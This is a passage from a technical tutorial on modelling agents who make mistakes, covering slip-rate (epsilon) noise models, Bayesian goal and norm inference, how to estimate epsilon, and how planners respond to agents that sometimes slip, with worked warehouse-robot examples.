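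The constant γ sets how fast confidence falls. After B's four waits, the largest ratio is 10/14. With γ = 2, β is 0.51, and the probability of the east shelf falls from 0.88 to 0.73. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent zigzags between three goals. The older formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, some steps later, gave another goal 0.995. By the end of the path, the new formula gave all three goals probabilities within 0.07 of each other. The new formula never changes the ranking of the goals, only the confidence. Because the ratio covers the whole path, confidence also stays low for a while after the agent stops moving erratically, a problem Masters and Sardina left for later work.

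The slip model with a fixed ε does neither of these things. B's four waits don't change A's belief, and if B paces up and down the row, A's belief returns to the prior. A still gives B's next step full weight, however erratic B becomes. An observer who estimates ε while watching B would start to give B's moves less weight, much as Masters and Sardina's formula does.

### When the plan itself is bad

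Many inefficient paths come from one bad plan rather than from separate slips. Suppose B needs a key to reach its shelf, but walks five cells past the key towards a locked door before turning back to fetch it. At ε = 0.1, those five steps lower the odds of the true goal by a factor of 46⁵, or about 200 million, relative to a goal for which they are efficient. A would need to see B take five steps back before the odds recovered. A person watching would probably conclude much sooner that B had forgotten the key.

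Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model this kind of mistake by giving the agent limited foresight. The agent explores possible future states one at a time and stops after a random number of them, 38 on average in their main experiments. It usually, but not always, explores the most promising state next. When it stops, it follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or it reaches a state the plan doesn't cover.

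Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) uses this model to infer an agent's goal. It is a *particle filter*, which tracks a limited set of weighted hypotheses instead of every possibility. Each hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and a partial plan.

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior, each with an empty plan.
2. At each time step, move every hypothetical agent one step along its plan. Run the planner only for those whose plan has run out or does not cover their present state.
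3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation, given the state that the hypothesis predicts.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the lightest. Optionally, try replacing a hypothesis's goal with one close to the agent's present state, or redo its plan from around the time when it stopped matching the observations.

The saving comes from step 2, because a plan that covers ten steps takes one search instead of ten.

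The hypothetical agents in SIPS never slip. Instead, an allowance for errors in the observer's view of the state plays the role of ε in the slip model and keeps a mismatch from eliminating a hypothesis. In the experiments this error had a standard deviation of a quarter of a cell, so each step at which the predicted position is one cell off lowers a hypothesis's weight by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The optional repairs in step 4 are therefore important when an agent's plans are very poor.

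The main baseline was a softmax model that computes a policy for every goal in advance. An answer counts as correct here if the true goal ranked highest three quarters of the way through the path.

| Test | Possible goals | SIPS: correct | Softmax: correct | SIPS: seconds per step | Softmax: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
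| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The softmax model's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, but they mostly reflect how much computation it needs, because its advance computation did not finish in the larger problems. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it concentrate on states from the test paths, which no real observer could know in advance, it scored 80%, 96% and 100% on the last three tests and beat SIPS on all of them. An adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was also more accurate than SIPS overall, though it took up to 30 times as long. SIPS also had an advantage because the inefficient paths came from the same kind of short-sighted planner that it assumes. It still did well on paths produced by five people, with 79% correct in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

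The stronger case for SIPS comes from mistakes that the agent can't undo. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind two doors and spends its only key on the first. Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that a plan to the goal still exists, and once none does, it treats all three gems as equally likely. The softmax model settled on the wrong gem. SIPS identified the blue gem as the agent turned towards the first door, because a short-sighted planner seeking that gem would head there. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to softmax noise, which makes an agent fairly likely to undo its earlier moves by chance. Under the softmax model, an agent that turns back for a key therefore reveals little about its goal.

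Sampling can also leave out an unlikely goal entirely. If A drew fifty hypotheses at random from its 1-to-99 belief, about 60% of the time none would have B heading east (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Without the repairs in step 4, the filter would then give the east shelf zero probability, just as a planner that had ruled it out at ε = 0 would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten hypotheses for each possible goal and a uniform prior, which makes it very unlikely that a goal is left out.

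When there are few possible goals, they can all be considered without sampling. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) creates one hypothesis for every combination of goal and starting state, then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of each observed action under it. This is exact Bayesian inference if the environment has no chance events. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) enumerates goals and policies in the same way, and can include several noise levels among the hypotheses. Its assistant works alongside the person whose goal it is inferring, and does not count its own actions as evidence because it could mistake its own guesses for signs of what the person wants.

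Hypotheses can also cover what the agent believes. If someone has moved the goods that B is after, B may drive straight to the wrong shelf. If A considered only goals, it would attribute this to a series of slips rather than a false belief. Ying and colleagues therefore infer goals and beliefs together, which makes the list of hypotheses longer. With 30 goals and 10 possible beliefs, there are 300 hypotheses.

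### Comparing the models with human judgement

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, put slips back into the short-sighted planner and added a third kind of mistake. Their model agent is a small program with three sources of noise:

- *Goal noise.* At each step, with probability ε_g, the agent confuses its goal with a similar one, or recovers from an earlier confusion. An agent that wants to spell "cower" may start building "cwoer".
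- *Plan noise.* The agent explores a limited, random number of states, as in SIPS, and does not always explore the most promising one.
- *Action noise.* With probability ε_a, the agent picks uniformly among the actions that it did not plan, so ε_a is a deviation rate, δ.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against human judgement in two settings. In the first, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind doors, and each key opens only one door. Participants watched 16 animated paths that paused at chosen moments, and at each pause they selected the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. Some paths were optimal, while others contained a few false steps, a detour back for a forgotten key, or a mistake that put the gem permanently out of reach. The researchers recruited 20 people, paid them according to their accuracy, and analysed the answers of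 18.

In the second setting, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words that the participants knew in advance. Its mistakes were misspelling the word, stacking blocks on top of others it would need later, and dropping blocks in the wrong place or picking them up by accident. Each participant saw 10 of the 16 sequences, and the analysis covers 27 of the 32 people recruited.

The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 with the blocks. Alanqary and colleagues got these figures by fitting the noise settings separately to every path, reasoning that people also adjust their assumptions to the individual they are watching. But fitting this way makes any model look better, and probably helps most when the model has several noise settings to adjust.

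The researchers removed one kind of noise at a time to find out which kinds mattered, and also ran a softmax model. In the maze, the full model matched people best when the agent had planned badly. The models with noise only in the actions did much worse there. On one path, the agent wants the red gem but uses its key on the first of two doors when it should have collected two more keys. People recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they could see that the agent would fail. The softmax model instead gave more probability to the yellow gem, the only gem the agent could still reach.

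The simpler models, softmax and the version without planning mistakes, did slightly better on the paths with a few false steps. Both include action noise, which was all a model needed for those paths. The version without action noise did much worse.

With the blocks, the full model fitted people's judgments best when the agent misspelled its word. Once the agent had stacked all the letters of "cower" in the wrong order, people were confident that "cower" was the goal, while the softmax model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the last step. Some of the simpler models again did slightly better than the full model on bad plans and bad moves. The softmax model's inferences even correlated highly with people's on the planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because these mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, so action noise could account for them. The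 version without action noise fitted worst on every kind of path.

Random moves seem worth including in a noise model in either setting, and they may be enough on their own when mistakes last only a step or two. Longer mistakes call for a model of how plans go wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from 45 people and 32 sequences that the researchers designed to show particular mistakes.

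Participants in both settings also had a short list of goals to choose from. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list and told 100 people that the agent might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. The computation needed for exact inference grows with the product of the number of goals, the search iterations per step and the number of steps. With 807 words, 100 iterations per step and ten steps, exact inference would take up to 807,000 iterations.

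Their alternative is a version of SIPS that generates possible goals after each action. A simple model of letter sequences completes the partial words on the table, and inverse planning then discards the completions that would make the agent's actions irrational. If the agent has put I on top of N and K, the model suggests "pink", but that word becomes implausible when the agent stacks a T on the P. The researchers measured how far each model's distribution of guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This hybrid of word completion and inverse planning scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and word completion alone 0.30 to 0.32. The margins are small, but the best match came from tracking only two hypotheses at a time. Like people, the hybrid was slow to drop words that the first few moves had wrongly suggested. It uses softmax noise, with a fitted β of 1, whereas Alanqary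 and colleagues used slips.

### Inferring a rule that a group follows

An observer can also pool evidence from several agents to learn what they have in common. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) studied a newcomer that tries to work out a community's rules by watching. The agents pick apples beside a river that gradually gets dirty. Some are cleaners and others are farmers, and the rules specify, for example, whose apples an agent may take and when a cleaner must clean.

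Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a shared norm as a rule that the agents comply with at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, averaged over all agents and steps. This makes ε the highest violation rate allowed, not the probability of a random move, since many random moves break no rule. With three agents, 300 steps and ε = 0.05, the agents could break a rule 45 times and it would still count as a norm. The learning uses softmax noise instead of ε. The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms and plans to respect them, losing 1 unit of reward each time they violate a prohibition. It raises its belief in a norm when the norm makes the observed actions more probable.

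Evidence for a prohibition can build up slowly. Suppose an agent has five equally attractive moves and a possible norm forbids one of them. Softmax with β = 1 gives the forbidden move a probability of 0.084 if the norm holds and 0.2 if it does not, so each permitted move adds 0.135 to the log-odds that the norm holds. Starting from the study's initial belief of 0.05, it takes 44 permitted moves in a row to reach 0.95, the level at which the newcomer adopts a norm. One violation cancels about six permitted moves. Under a slip model with ε = 0.1 and the four permitted moves tied, it would take 30 permitted moves to reach 0.95, but one violation would cancel about 11.

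In the experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. With five norms in force, it had learned 83% of them by the end (its *recall*), but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real (its *precision*), or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. With one norm in force, recall was 57% and precision was 6%. More observation did not improve precision, which fell in the five-norm case from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

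Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two main causes for the imaginary norms. First, the newcomer sometimes mistook a side effect for a rule. For instance, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move about while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden then. Second, the newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately, because considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too long. When a cleaner cleans a river that is 45% dirty, the action supports both "clean above 30%" and "clean above 40%". The newcomer became more confident in both rules, whereas a learner that compared combinations could see that one of them already explains the action.

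The newcomer also failed to learn one real norm properly. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often failed to because they had to chase the cleaner to hand them over. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this norm was only about 0.4. It often concluded that the norm didn't exist, when the norm was just hard to obey.

Suppose, for example, that farmers bound by the norm manage to pay on 40% of occasions, and farmers who are not bound pay on 5%. An observer sees 4 payments on 10 occasions. If the observer assumes that people obey a real norm 95% of the time, each payment multiplies the odds of the norm by 19 and each failure divides them by 19, so the odds fall by a factor of 361. An observer who knows that the norm is hard to keep multiplies the odds by 8 for each payment and by 0.63 for each failure, so the odds rise by a factor of 260. The two observers reach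 opposite conclusions from the same data because they assume different failure rates. Using a single ε for all norms can't fix this, because a failure rate high enough for the payment norm would be far too high for a rule that is easy to follow.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups of three learners with no experienced agents to watch. Each learner tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence for those norms. The groups converged on shared norms, but many of these, such as not moving while facing east, served no purpose. Adding up log-odds across agents treats their actions as independent evidence, but the actions in these groups weren't independent because each learner was partly copying the others.

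## Setting or estimating epsilon

A modeller can fix ε by hand, fit it to past behaviour, keep a probability distribution over it, or track it for each agent while the agent acts. Each option needs more data or computation than the one before. A fixed value is enough when ε only has to keep the planner from ruling out the truth. Fitting makes sense when there are long logs of trips with known goals. A distribution is better when the logs are short or the goal is uncertain. Tracking is for agents whose behaviour changes over time, such as a robot with a loosening wheel.

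### Choosing a value by hand

With no data at all, it is easier to decide how much one step should count as evidence than to guess a slip rate. Suppose a step that is best only for the east shelf should multiply the odds of that shelf by L. Solving the slip formula for ε gives

ε = m / (L + m − 1)

With five actions, L = 46 gives the familiar ε = 0.1.

If the robot heads east on one trip in a hundred, A needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801 to go from 1% to 99% sure that this is such a trip. Two steps east are enough if L is at least 99, and three are enough if L is at least 21.4. Any ε between about 0.05 and 0.2 therefore gives the same result, three steps, so a rough guess at ε is good enough. Estimating how often a tight crossing goes wrong needs a more accurate ε, because that risk rises almost in proportion to ε when ε is small.

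### Counting deviations when the goal is known

Once B has arrived at a shelf, A knows where B was going and can go back through the log to count the steps that departed from the plan. With d deviations in T steps and one best action at each step, the estimates are

δ = d/T and ε = δ · m/(m − 1)

Three deviations in 40 steps give δ = 0.075 and, with five actions, ε = 0.094.

When k of the m actions are tied for best, a random draw shows up as a deviation with probability (m − k)/m, so ε is roughly the number of deviations divided by the sum of these probabilities over all steps. If B had two moves tied for best at half of its 40 steps, the sum is 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 = 28, and the estimate rises to 3/28 ≈ 0.107.

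Forty steps is a small sample, so the estimate is uncertain. A *Beta distribution* conveniently expresses this uncertainty because its two parameters act like counts. A prior of Beta(a, b) on δ is equivalent to A having already seen a deviations and b planned moves. Once A has seen the log, the distribution is Beta(a + d, b + T − d), with mean (a + d)/(a + b + T). The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(4, 38). Its mean is 0.095, so ε is about 0.12, and 90% of the probability lies between ε = 0.04 and 0.22.

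Records from similar robots make the estimate of ε more precise. If those robots deviated on 8 steps out of 100, and A treats those steps as B's own, the prior is Beta(8, 92) and the estimate becomes 0.098. A may then be slow to notice if B deviates more often than the others.

A log without deviations gives an estimate of zero, which brings back the failure ε was meant to prevent, even though B may still slip sometimes. The chance of T clean steps is (1 − δ)ᵀ, which stays above 5% until δ reaches about 3/T (because ln 20 ≈ 3). After 40 clean steps, δ could still be about 0.075, the rate A would have estimated from three deviations in 40 steps. A would need about 300 clean steps to bring this limit down to 1%. The flat prior avoids the zero estimate because the posterior mean after T clean steps is 1/(T + 2), or 0.024 for T = 40.

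These calculations treat deviations as independent events. If all three were waits behind the same parked trolley, they had a single cause, and A's interval for B's slip rate should be even wider.

### When the goal is unknown too

A can't tell which moves were deviations without knowing B's goal. Suppose B starts in the middle of the row and makes ten moves: seven east, two west and one wait. If B wants the east shelf, it has deviated three times, and the best fit is δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.375. If it wants the west shelf, it has deviated eight times, and the best fit is δ = 0.8. With five actions, that means ε = 1, so B moves entirely at random whatever its goal.

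The path has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ under the first explanation and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ under the second, which favours the east shelf by 339 to 1. With ε fixed at 0.1, the same moves favour it by 46⁵ (about 200 million) to 1. The ratio is much smaller when ε is fitted because any goal can account for any path if the agent is noisy enough. The difference matters if B rarely goes east. If the prior odds on the east shelf are 1 to 99, A ends up almost certain of the east shelf with ε fixed, but with ε fitted, A still sees a chance of nearly one in four that B wants the west shelf and is moving at random.

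Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences and error rates from the same choices. Carbone and Hey show that if the error rate is constant but unknown, the best-fitting preferences are the ones that mispredict the fewest answers. The same is true of goals, provided each step has one best action and the agent does better than chance. Carbone and Hey also found that the best-fitting account of errors depended on the theory of preferences they combined it with.

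The most practical remedy is to estimate ε from trips whose goals are already known and use that estimate as a prior for new trips. This is reasonable because the rate of random moves doesn't usually depend on the goal. For example, a robot's wheels are usually no less reliable when it heads for a different shelf.

### Averaging over every noise level

Orseau and colleagues do not pick a noise level at all. For each goal, they average the probability of the path over every value from 0 to 1, all weighted equally. What they call ε is the deviation rate δ. Let T⁺ be the number of steps that were best for goal g, and k_t the number of equally good actions at step t. Their formula is then

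P(path | g) = Π_(best steps) 1/k_t · Π_(other steps) 1/(m − k_t) · 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The last factor is the value of the integral ∫₀¹ (1 − δ)^(T⁺) · δ^(T − T⁺) dδ.

How easily the noise level can be integrated out depends on how the noise is defined. Orseau and colleagues exclude the best actions from the random draw, so each best step contributes a factor of (1 − δ)/k_t and each other step a factor of δ/(m − k_t). The noise level therefore enters the product only as a power of 1 − δ times a power of δ, which has a known integral. In the standard formula, a best step contributes (1 − ε)/k_t + ε/m. This sum changes with the number of ties, and a product of many such sums has no comparably short integral.

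For the ten moves above, each step has one best action, and the formula gives

- east shelf, T⁺ = 7: (1/4)³ · 1/(11 × 120) = 1.18 × 10⁻⁵
- west shelf, T⁺ = 2: (1/4)⁸ · 1/(11 × 45) = 3.08 × 10⁻⁸

The ratio is 384 to 1, close to the 339 to 1 from the best-fitting values. If A starts with odds of 1 to 99 that B wants the east shelf, its probability for that goal is now 0.795. A also estimates the noise for each goal. The mean of δ is 0.33 if B wants the east shelf and 0.75 if it wants the west one.

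Equal weights are a strong assumption because they make a robot that deviates on 90% of its steps as plausible beforehand as one that deviates on 10%. They also allow for robots that avoid their goal more reliably than a random mover would. To use a Beta(a, b) prior instead of the flat one, A replaces the last factor with B(a + T − T⁺, b + T⁺)/B(a, b), where B(·, ·) is the Beta function. The table shows how much the prior matters when A initially gives the east shelf a probability of 1% and B then moves only east.

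| What A assumes about δ | Belief in east after 3 steps | Steps needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.08 | 0.999 | 3 |
| Beta(1, 9), mean 0.1 | 0.991 | 3 |
| Flat from 0 to 0.8 | 0.612 | 6 |
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 0.393 | 7 |

A prior worth only ten imaginary steps is nearly as good as knowing the rate.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. They compared how well the triangle's path fitted two models, an agent with one of these goals and a device with no goal. They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the path. Lower values mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 means that one model gives the path e times the probability that the other does.

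On one path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough, so at least 15 of its moves were deviations. The agent model still fitted the path better than the device model, scoring 72.0 against 83.5, where lower is better.

On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned towards the green one before it arrived. The agent model with a fixed goal scored 92.1, because it had to treat much of the path as noise. The device model scored 64.5, so an observer with only these two models would have concluded, at odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle had no goal. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and the agent model's score fell to 30.3. The closed formula did not combine well with goal switching, so they averaged over 50 evenly spaced noise levels for this path. A high noise estimate can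 therefore mean that the list of goals is wrong or that the agent has changed its mind, and estimating ε more carefully will not correct for either.

The last path was 100 uniformly random moves. The device model scored 141.6 and the agent model 144.1, both slightly worse than the 138.6 of a model that gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter. The best-fitting noise level for the agent model was around 0.6, which is about what pure chance produces on a grid with many ties. A random mover with four actions deviates on 75% of steps where one action is best and on 50% where two are tied. In the standard formula, a deviation rate of 0.6 therefore corresponds to an ε close to 1, and it does not mean that the agent pursues its goal 40% of the time.

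### Error rates in laboratory games

Published experiments give some idea of realistic values of epsilon for people. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) had students play 18 different two-person games in which each player chose once, without seeing the other's choice. The students got no feedback between games, so the results show how people play before they learn. Some students saw every payoff from the start, while others had to click to see payoffs one at a time, which let the researchers record what they looked at.

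The statistical model assumes that each person follows one decision rule throughout. Errors follow the standard slip formula, with two to four options per game and a separate ε for each rule. These are the estimates for the rules that a noticeable share of people seemed to follow:

| Decision rule | ε, payoffs hidden | ε, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the other player's options as equally likely | 0.29 | 0.29 |
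| Best reply to someone who follows the rule above | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Rule out the other player's clearly bad options, treat the rest as equally likely | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Play the equilibrium | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe these rates, except for the 0.70, as comparable to those that Harless and Camerer found in choices between gambles, although the rate for gambles is δ, not ε.

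The 0.70 seems to come from fitting the wrong rule, with a high ε, to people who followed other rules. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues added records of what people had looked at, the rule's estimated share of the population fell from 17.5% to zero, and the seven people it had seemed to describe were reassigned to four other rules. But the extra data raised ε for the simplest rule in the table, from 0.29 to about 0.5 for choices where the person's clicks closely fitted the rule, and that rule now covered 45% of people instead of 24%. So the estimate of ε for the same rule in the same experiment depended on what other data the model was fitted to.

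No value of ε would make the assumption that everyone plays the equilibrium fit the students' choices. When one option paid more whatever the other player did, students who had to look up the payoffs chose it 86% of the time. In games with three options where finding the equilibrium took three rounds of eliminating bad options, they made the equilibrium choice 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 33%, and adding random slips to equilibrium play can't lower the rate below that, so these students were following a different rule. Training made a large difference. Twelve students who had been taught the relevant game theory, and were paid for finding the equilibrium, made the equilibrium choice 95% of the time.

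Error rates also affect which theory fits best. In *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements* (Harless and Camerer, 1995), the same kind of analysis reversed earlier conclusions about how well refinements of the Nash equilibrium predict play. Those conclusions came from counting the choices that fitted a theory. For repeated games, Bland (2020) compared 60 versions of a model that estimates how many people use each strategy. The usual method assumed that everyone trembles at the same rate, but the version Bland selected lets the rate vary with the strategy.

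A planner dealing with unfamiliar people could reasonably start with a Beta prior on ε centred between 0.2 and 0.3. But the evidence for that range comes from abstract payoff tables, and people walking across a warehouse probably make far fewer mistakes about which way to go.

### Tracking the noise while an agent acts

A planner can also keep updating its estimate during an encounter. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz do this for softmax noise by keeping a distribution over the parameter β, where a higher β means a more reliable agent. If the planner knows the action values and the other agent faces the same decision every time, the planner only has to store the number of choices and the total value of the actions chosen.

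In the example, the three actions are worth 0, 2 and 10. The starting distribution is almost flat, but it has a mean β of 10 and predicts the best action with probability 0.988. This probability rises to 0.996 after three best choices in a row, and to 0.9996 after 30. If the agent instead chooses each action once, the mean of β falls from 10 to 0.11 and the probability of the best action falls to 0.55. After 30 choices spread evenly over the three actions, it is 0.40. The rapid fall is reassuring, but a flat prior on β is far from neutral, because most of its weight is on values so high that the agent would almost never make a mistake.

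When the other agent's goals and beliefs are also unknown, an earlier version of the paper by Guo and Gmytrasiewicz adds β to the unknowns that make up a type and updates them all together, which they note is quite difficult to compute in realistic cases. Uniform slips take less computation. If B ignores its own slips when it plans, its best actions are the same at every ε, so A can plan once per goal and then try 50 noise levels with a few multiplications each. If B allows for its slips, its route can differ at every noise level, so A has to plan 50 times per goal.

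Simply accumulating counts makes A slow to notice changes. Say B deviates on 16 of its first 200 steps, and then a wheel comes loose and it deviates on 6 of the next 20. The overall count puts δ at 22/220 = 0.10. A running average gives old steps less weight:

new δ = 0.95 · old δ + 0.05 · (1 if B deviated, 0 if not)

After the same 220 steps, this gives about 0.22. But the estimate is noisy. Even if B's true rate stayed at 0.08, the running average would typically be 0.04 too high or too low.

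People can become unpredictable much more suddenly than wheels do, for example when someone notices a spill that the robot can't see. To react quickly, a robot can consider two noise levels and compare how well each predicts a person's steps. Suppose it gives ε = 0.1 a probability of 95% and ε = 0.9 a probability of 5%, and believes that the person is walking east. Each unexpected step is nine times as likely under the higher value (0.18 ÷ 0.02). After one such step, the probability of the higher value is 0.32, after two it is 0.81, and after three 0.97. Over these three steps, the predicted probability of an eastward next step falls from 0.89 to 0.30. The forecast spreads out over the surrounding cells, and a planner that uses it will leave the person more room. Ordinary steps reverse this change more slowly, since each is only 3.3 times as likely under the lower value (0.92 ÷ 0.28).

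This fails after a long run of predictable behaviour. Fifty predictable steps make the higher value so improbable that it would take 29 unexpected steps in a row to make it the more probable one again. The remedy, which Orseau and colleagues used for goals, is to allow a small chance at every step that the agent has changed. If the probability of the higher value never falls below 1%, three unexpected steps raise it to 0.88, however long the person has behaved predictably.

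### Different uses, different values

If A has logged 40 of B's steps, including three deviations, and needs a single number for predicting B's next move, the best choice is the mean of the distribution, which is δ = 0.095 under the flat prior. Moderate errors in this number do limited harm to predictions. If B's true rate is 0.08, assuming half of that lowers the probability that A gives to a typical 100-step path by a factor of about 5, and assuming double lowers it by a factor of about 17. Assuming 0.001 lowers it by a factor of nearly a trillion, so a guess that is somewhat too high is much safer than one close to zero.

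For safe planning, the upper end of the distribution can matter more than the middle. In the earlier crossing example, A collides if B waits once and otherwise moves east. At δ = 0.075, this happens on about 6% of crossings. But there is a 5% chance that B's δ is above 0.178, and at 0.178 it happens on about 10%. For a single crossing, A can average the risk over the distribution, which gives 6.6%. Over a thousand crossings with the same robot, the uncertainty doesn't average out, because if B's δ is high, it is high on every crossing. A planner that must keep collisions below a set limit should therefore plan with the higher δ until it has a longer log, though it can still use the mean to infer B's goal.

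A model of human judgement needs a different value of ε, the error rate that people assume in others. Alanqary and colleagues fitted their noise settings to participants' guesses about animated agents. The researchers had designed the agents' paths, so there was no true slip rate for the settings to match. A fitted value can also reflect factors unrelated to the agent, such as a participant's reluctance to give a confident answer. If people expect more mistakes than the agent makes, the ε that best reproduces their judgements will overstate the uncertainty of the agent's next move.

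## Planning a reply to agents who sometimes slip

Once A has settled on a goal for B and a value for ε, B's moves have known probabilities, and A is the only one left with decisions to make. Let b* be the move B plans in state s, R(s, a, b) A's reward for a step, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If A does a and B does b, the result is worth

G(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′)

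to A, where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The value of the present state is

V(s) = max_a [(1 − ε) · G(s, a, b*) + (ε/m) · Σ_b G(s, a, b)]

A can start with any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, about 90 passes remove at least 99% of it. The best reply in each state is the action that gives the maximum. With several other agents, b becomes a list of their moves, and if they slip independently, its probability is the product of the individual probabilities.

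This works only for small problems. In the main tests by Zhu and Lin, two agents on an 8 × 8 map have 930 possible states. Four agents on a 12 × 12 map have about 55 million, and 50 agents on the largest map have about 10¹⁴⁵.

The equation also assumes that B does not react to A's plans. B's policy can depend on where A is, because A's position is part of the state, but it can't depend on what A is about to do. Two drivers who each watch for the other to give way break this assumption. A can partly address this by learning how B's moves vary with its own. Mukherjee, in *Handling Interaction Uncertainty in Decentralized Multi-Agent Task and Motion Planning*, took this approach with pairs of robot arms on tasks such as lifting a block, cleaning under it and putting it back. The planning robot learned from experience how likely each joint action was to have each effect, and in most settings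 the pair eventually finished the task.

### When the best reply changes

A small change in ε usually leaves the best reply as it was. The reply changes only where a second option overtakes the first. Suppose the first option is better by D if B does as planned, and the second is better by U if B moves at random. The first option is worth choosing as long as (1 − ε) · D > ε · U, which means as long as ε is below

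ε* = D / (D + U)

If D and U are not both positive, one option is at least as good at every ε and there is no threshold.

The *penalty game* from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) is a convenient test. Two players each choose one of three options without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
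|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Say B plans to play 1. A can match it or play the safe option, 2.

- If B does as planned, matching pays 10 and the safe option pays 0, so D = 10.
- If B moves at random, matching pays (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average and the safe option pays 2/3, so U = 30.67.

The threshold is 10/40.67 ≈ 0.246. At that point both options are worth only about 0.16, so the safe option protects A from a loss but earns very little. The pair would get 2 if B planned the safe option too, but that depends on how B allows for A's slips.

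Now suppose every slip is the worst possible one for A. After a slip, matching then yields −100 and the safe option yields 0, so U rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 10/110 ≈ 0.091. The table gives both thresholds for other penalties.

| Penalty | ε* for random slips | ε* for worst-case slips |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| −30 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| −100 | 0.246 | 0.091 |
| −1,000 | 0.029 | 0.0099 |

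With random slips, a penalty milder than −8 never makes the safe option better, even if B is completely random. The two thresholds for a penalty of −100 correspond to similar chances of disaster, although the thresholds themselves are far apart. At ε = 0.246, B slips and lands on option 3 with probability 0.082, which is not far from the other threshold of 0.091. The two assumptions mainly differ in how many slips end badly.

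The same formula applies at the warehouse crossing. B is in the crossing and A is waiting beside the row. A can enter as B leaves, or wait two steps longer until B is too far away to come back in one move. If a collision is as bad as C steps of delay, then D = 2. A random move leaves B standing in the crossing one time in five, so U = C/5 − 2 and ε* = 10/C. At ε = 0.1, A should wait if a collision is worse than 100 steps of delay. If every slip were the worst possible move, the threshold would be 2/C, and at the same ε A should wait if a collision is worse than 20 steps.

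These thresholds are exact for a single choice. Over many steps, the value of the next state also depends on ε, so the difference between two options is no longer linear in ε. A planner has to solve the value equation at several values of ε and see where the best action changes.

### Planning for the worst slip

To plan against worst-case slips, A replaces the average in the value equation with a minimum:

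V(s) = max_a [(1 − ε) · G(s, a, b*) + ε · min_b G(s, a, b)]

Research on robot control uses a similar equation for disturbances to a robot's own actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) supposed that at each step, with probability α, an adversary takes over and chooses the most damaging action, which resembles a sudden push. Their other version blends the robot's action a with an adversary's action a′ at every step, giving (1 − α) · a + α · a′. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight the robot wasn't expected to have. Simulated robots trained this way coped better with pushes and changes in mass. They also did better when nothing disturbed them, so training against an adversary seems to help learning in general as well as protect against slips.

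Tessler and colleagues proved that a robot facing sudden pushes never needs to randomise its own actions, because either the robot or the adversary is in control on any given step. They also showed that this result fails for the blended version. It can fail for A too, because A's move and B's worst slip happen together, and an adversary who can predict A's move can choose the slip that hurts A most. The equation above lets the worst slip depend on A's move, which avoids this complication but makes the equation somewhat pessimistic.

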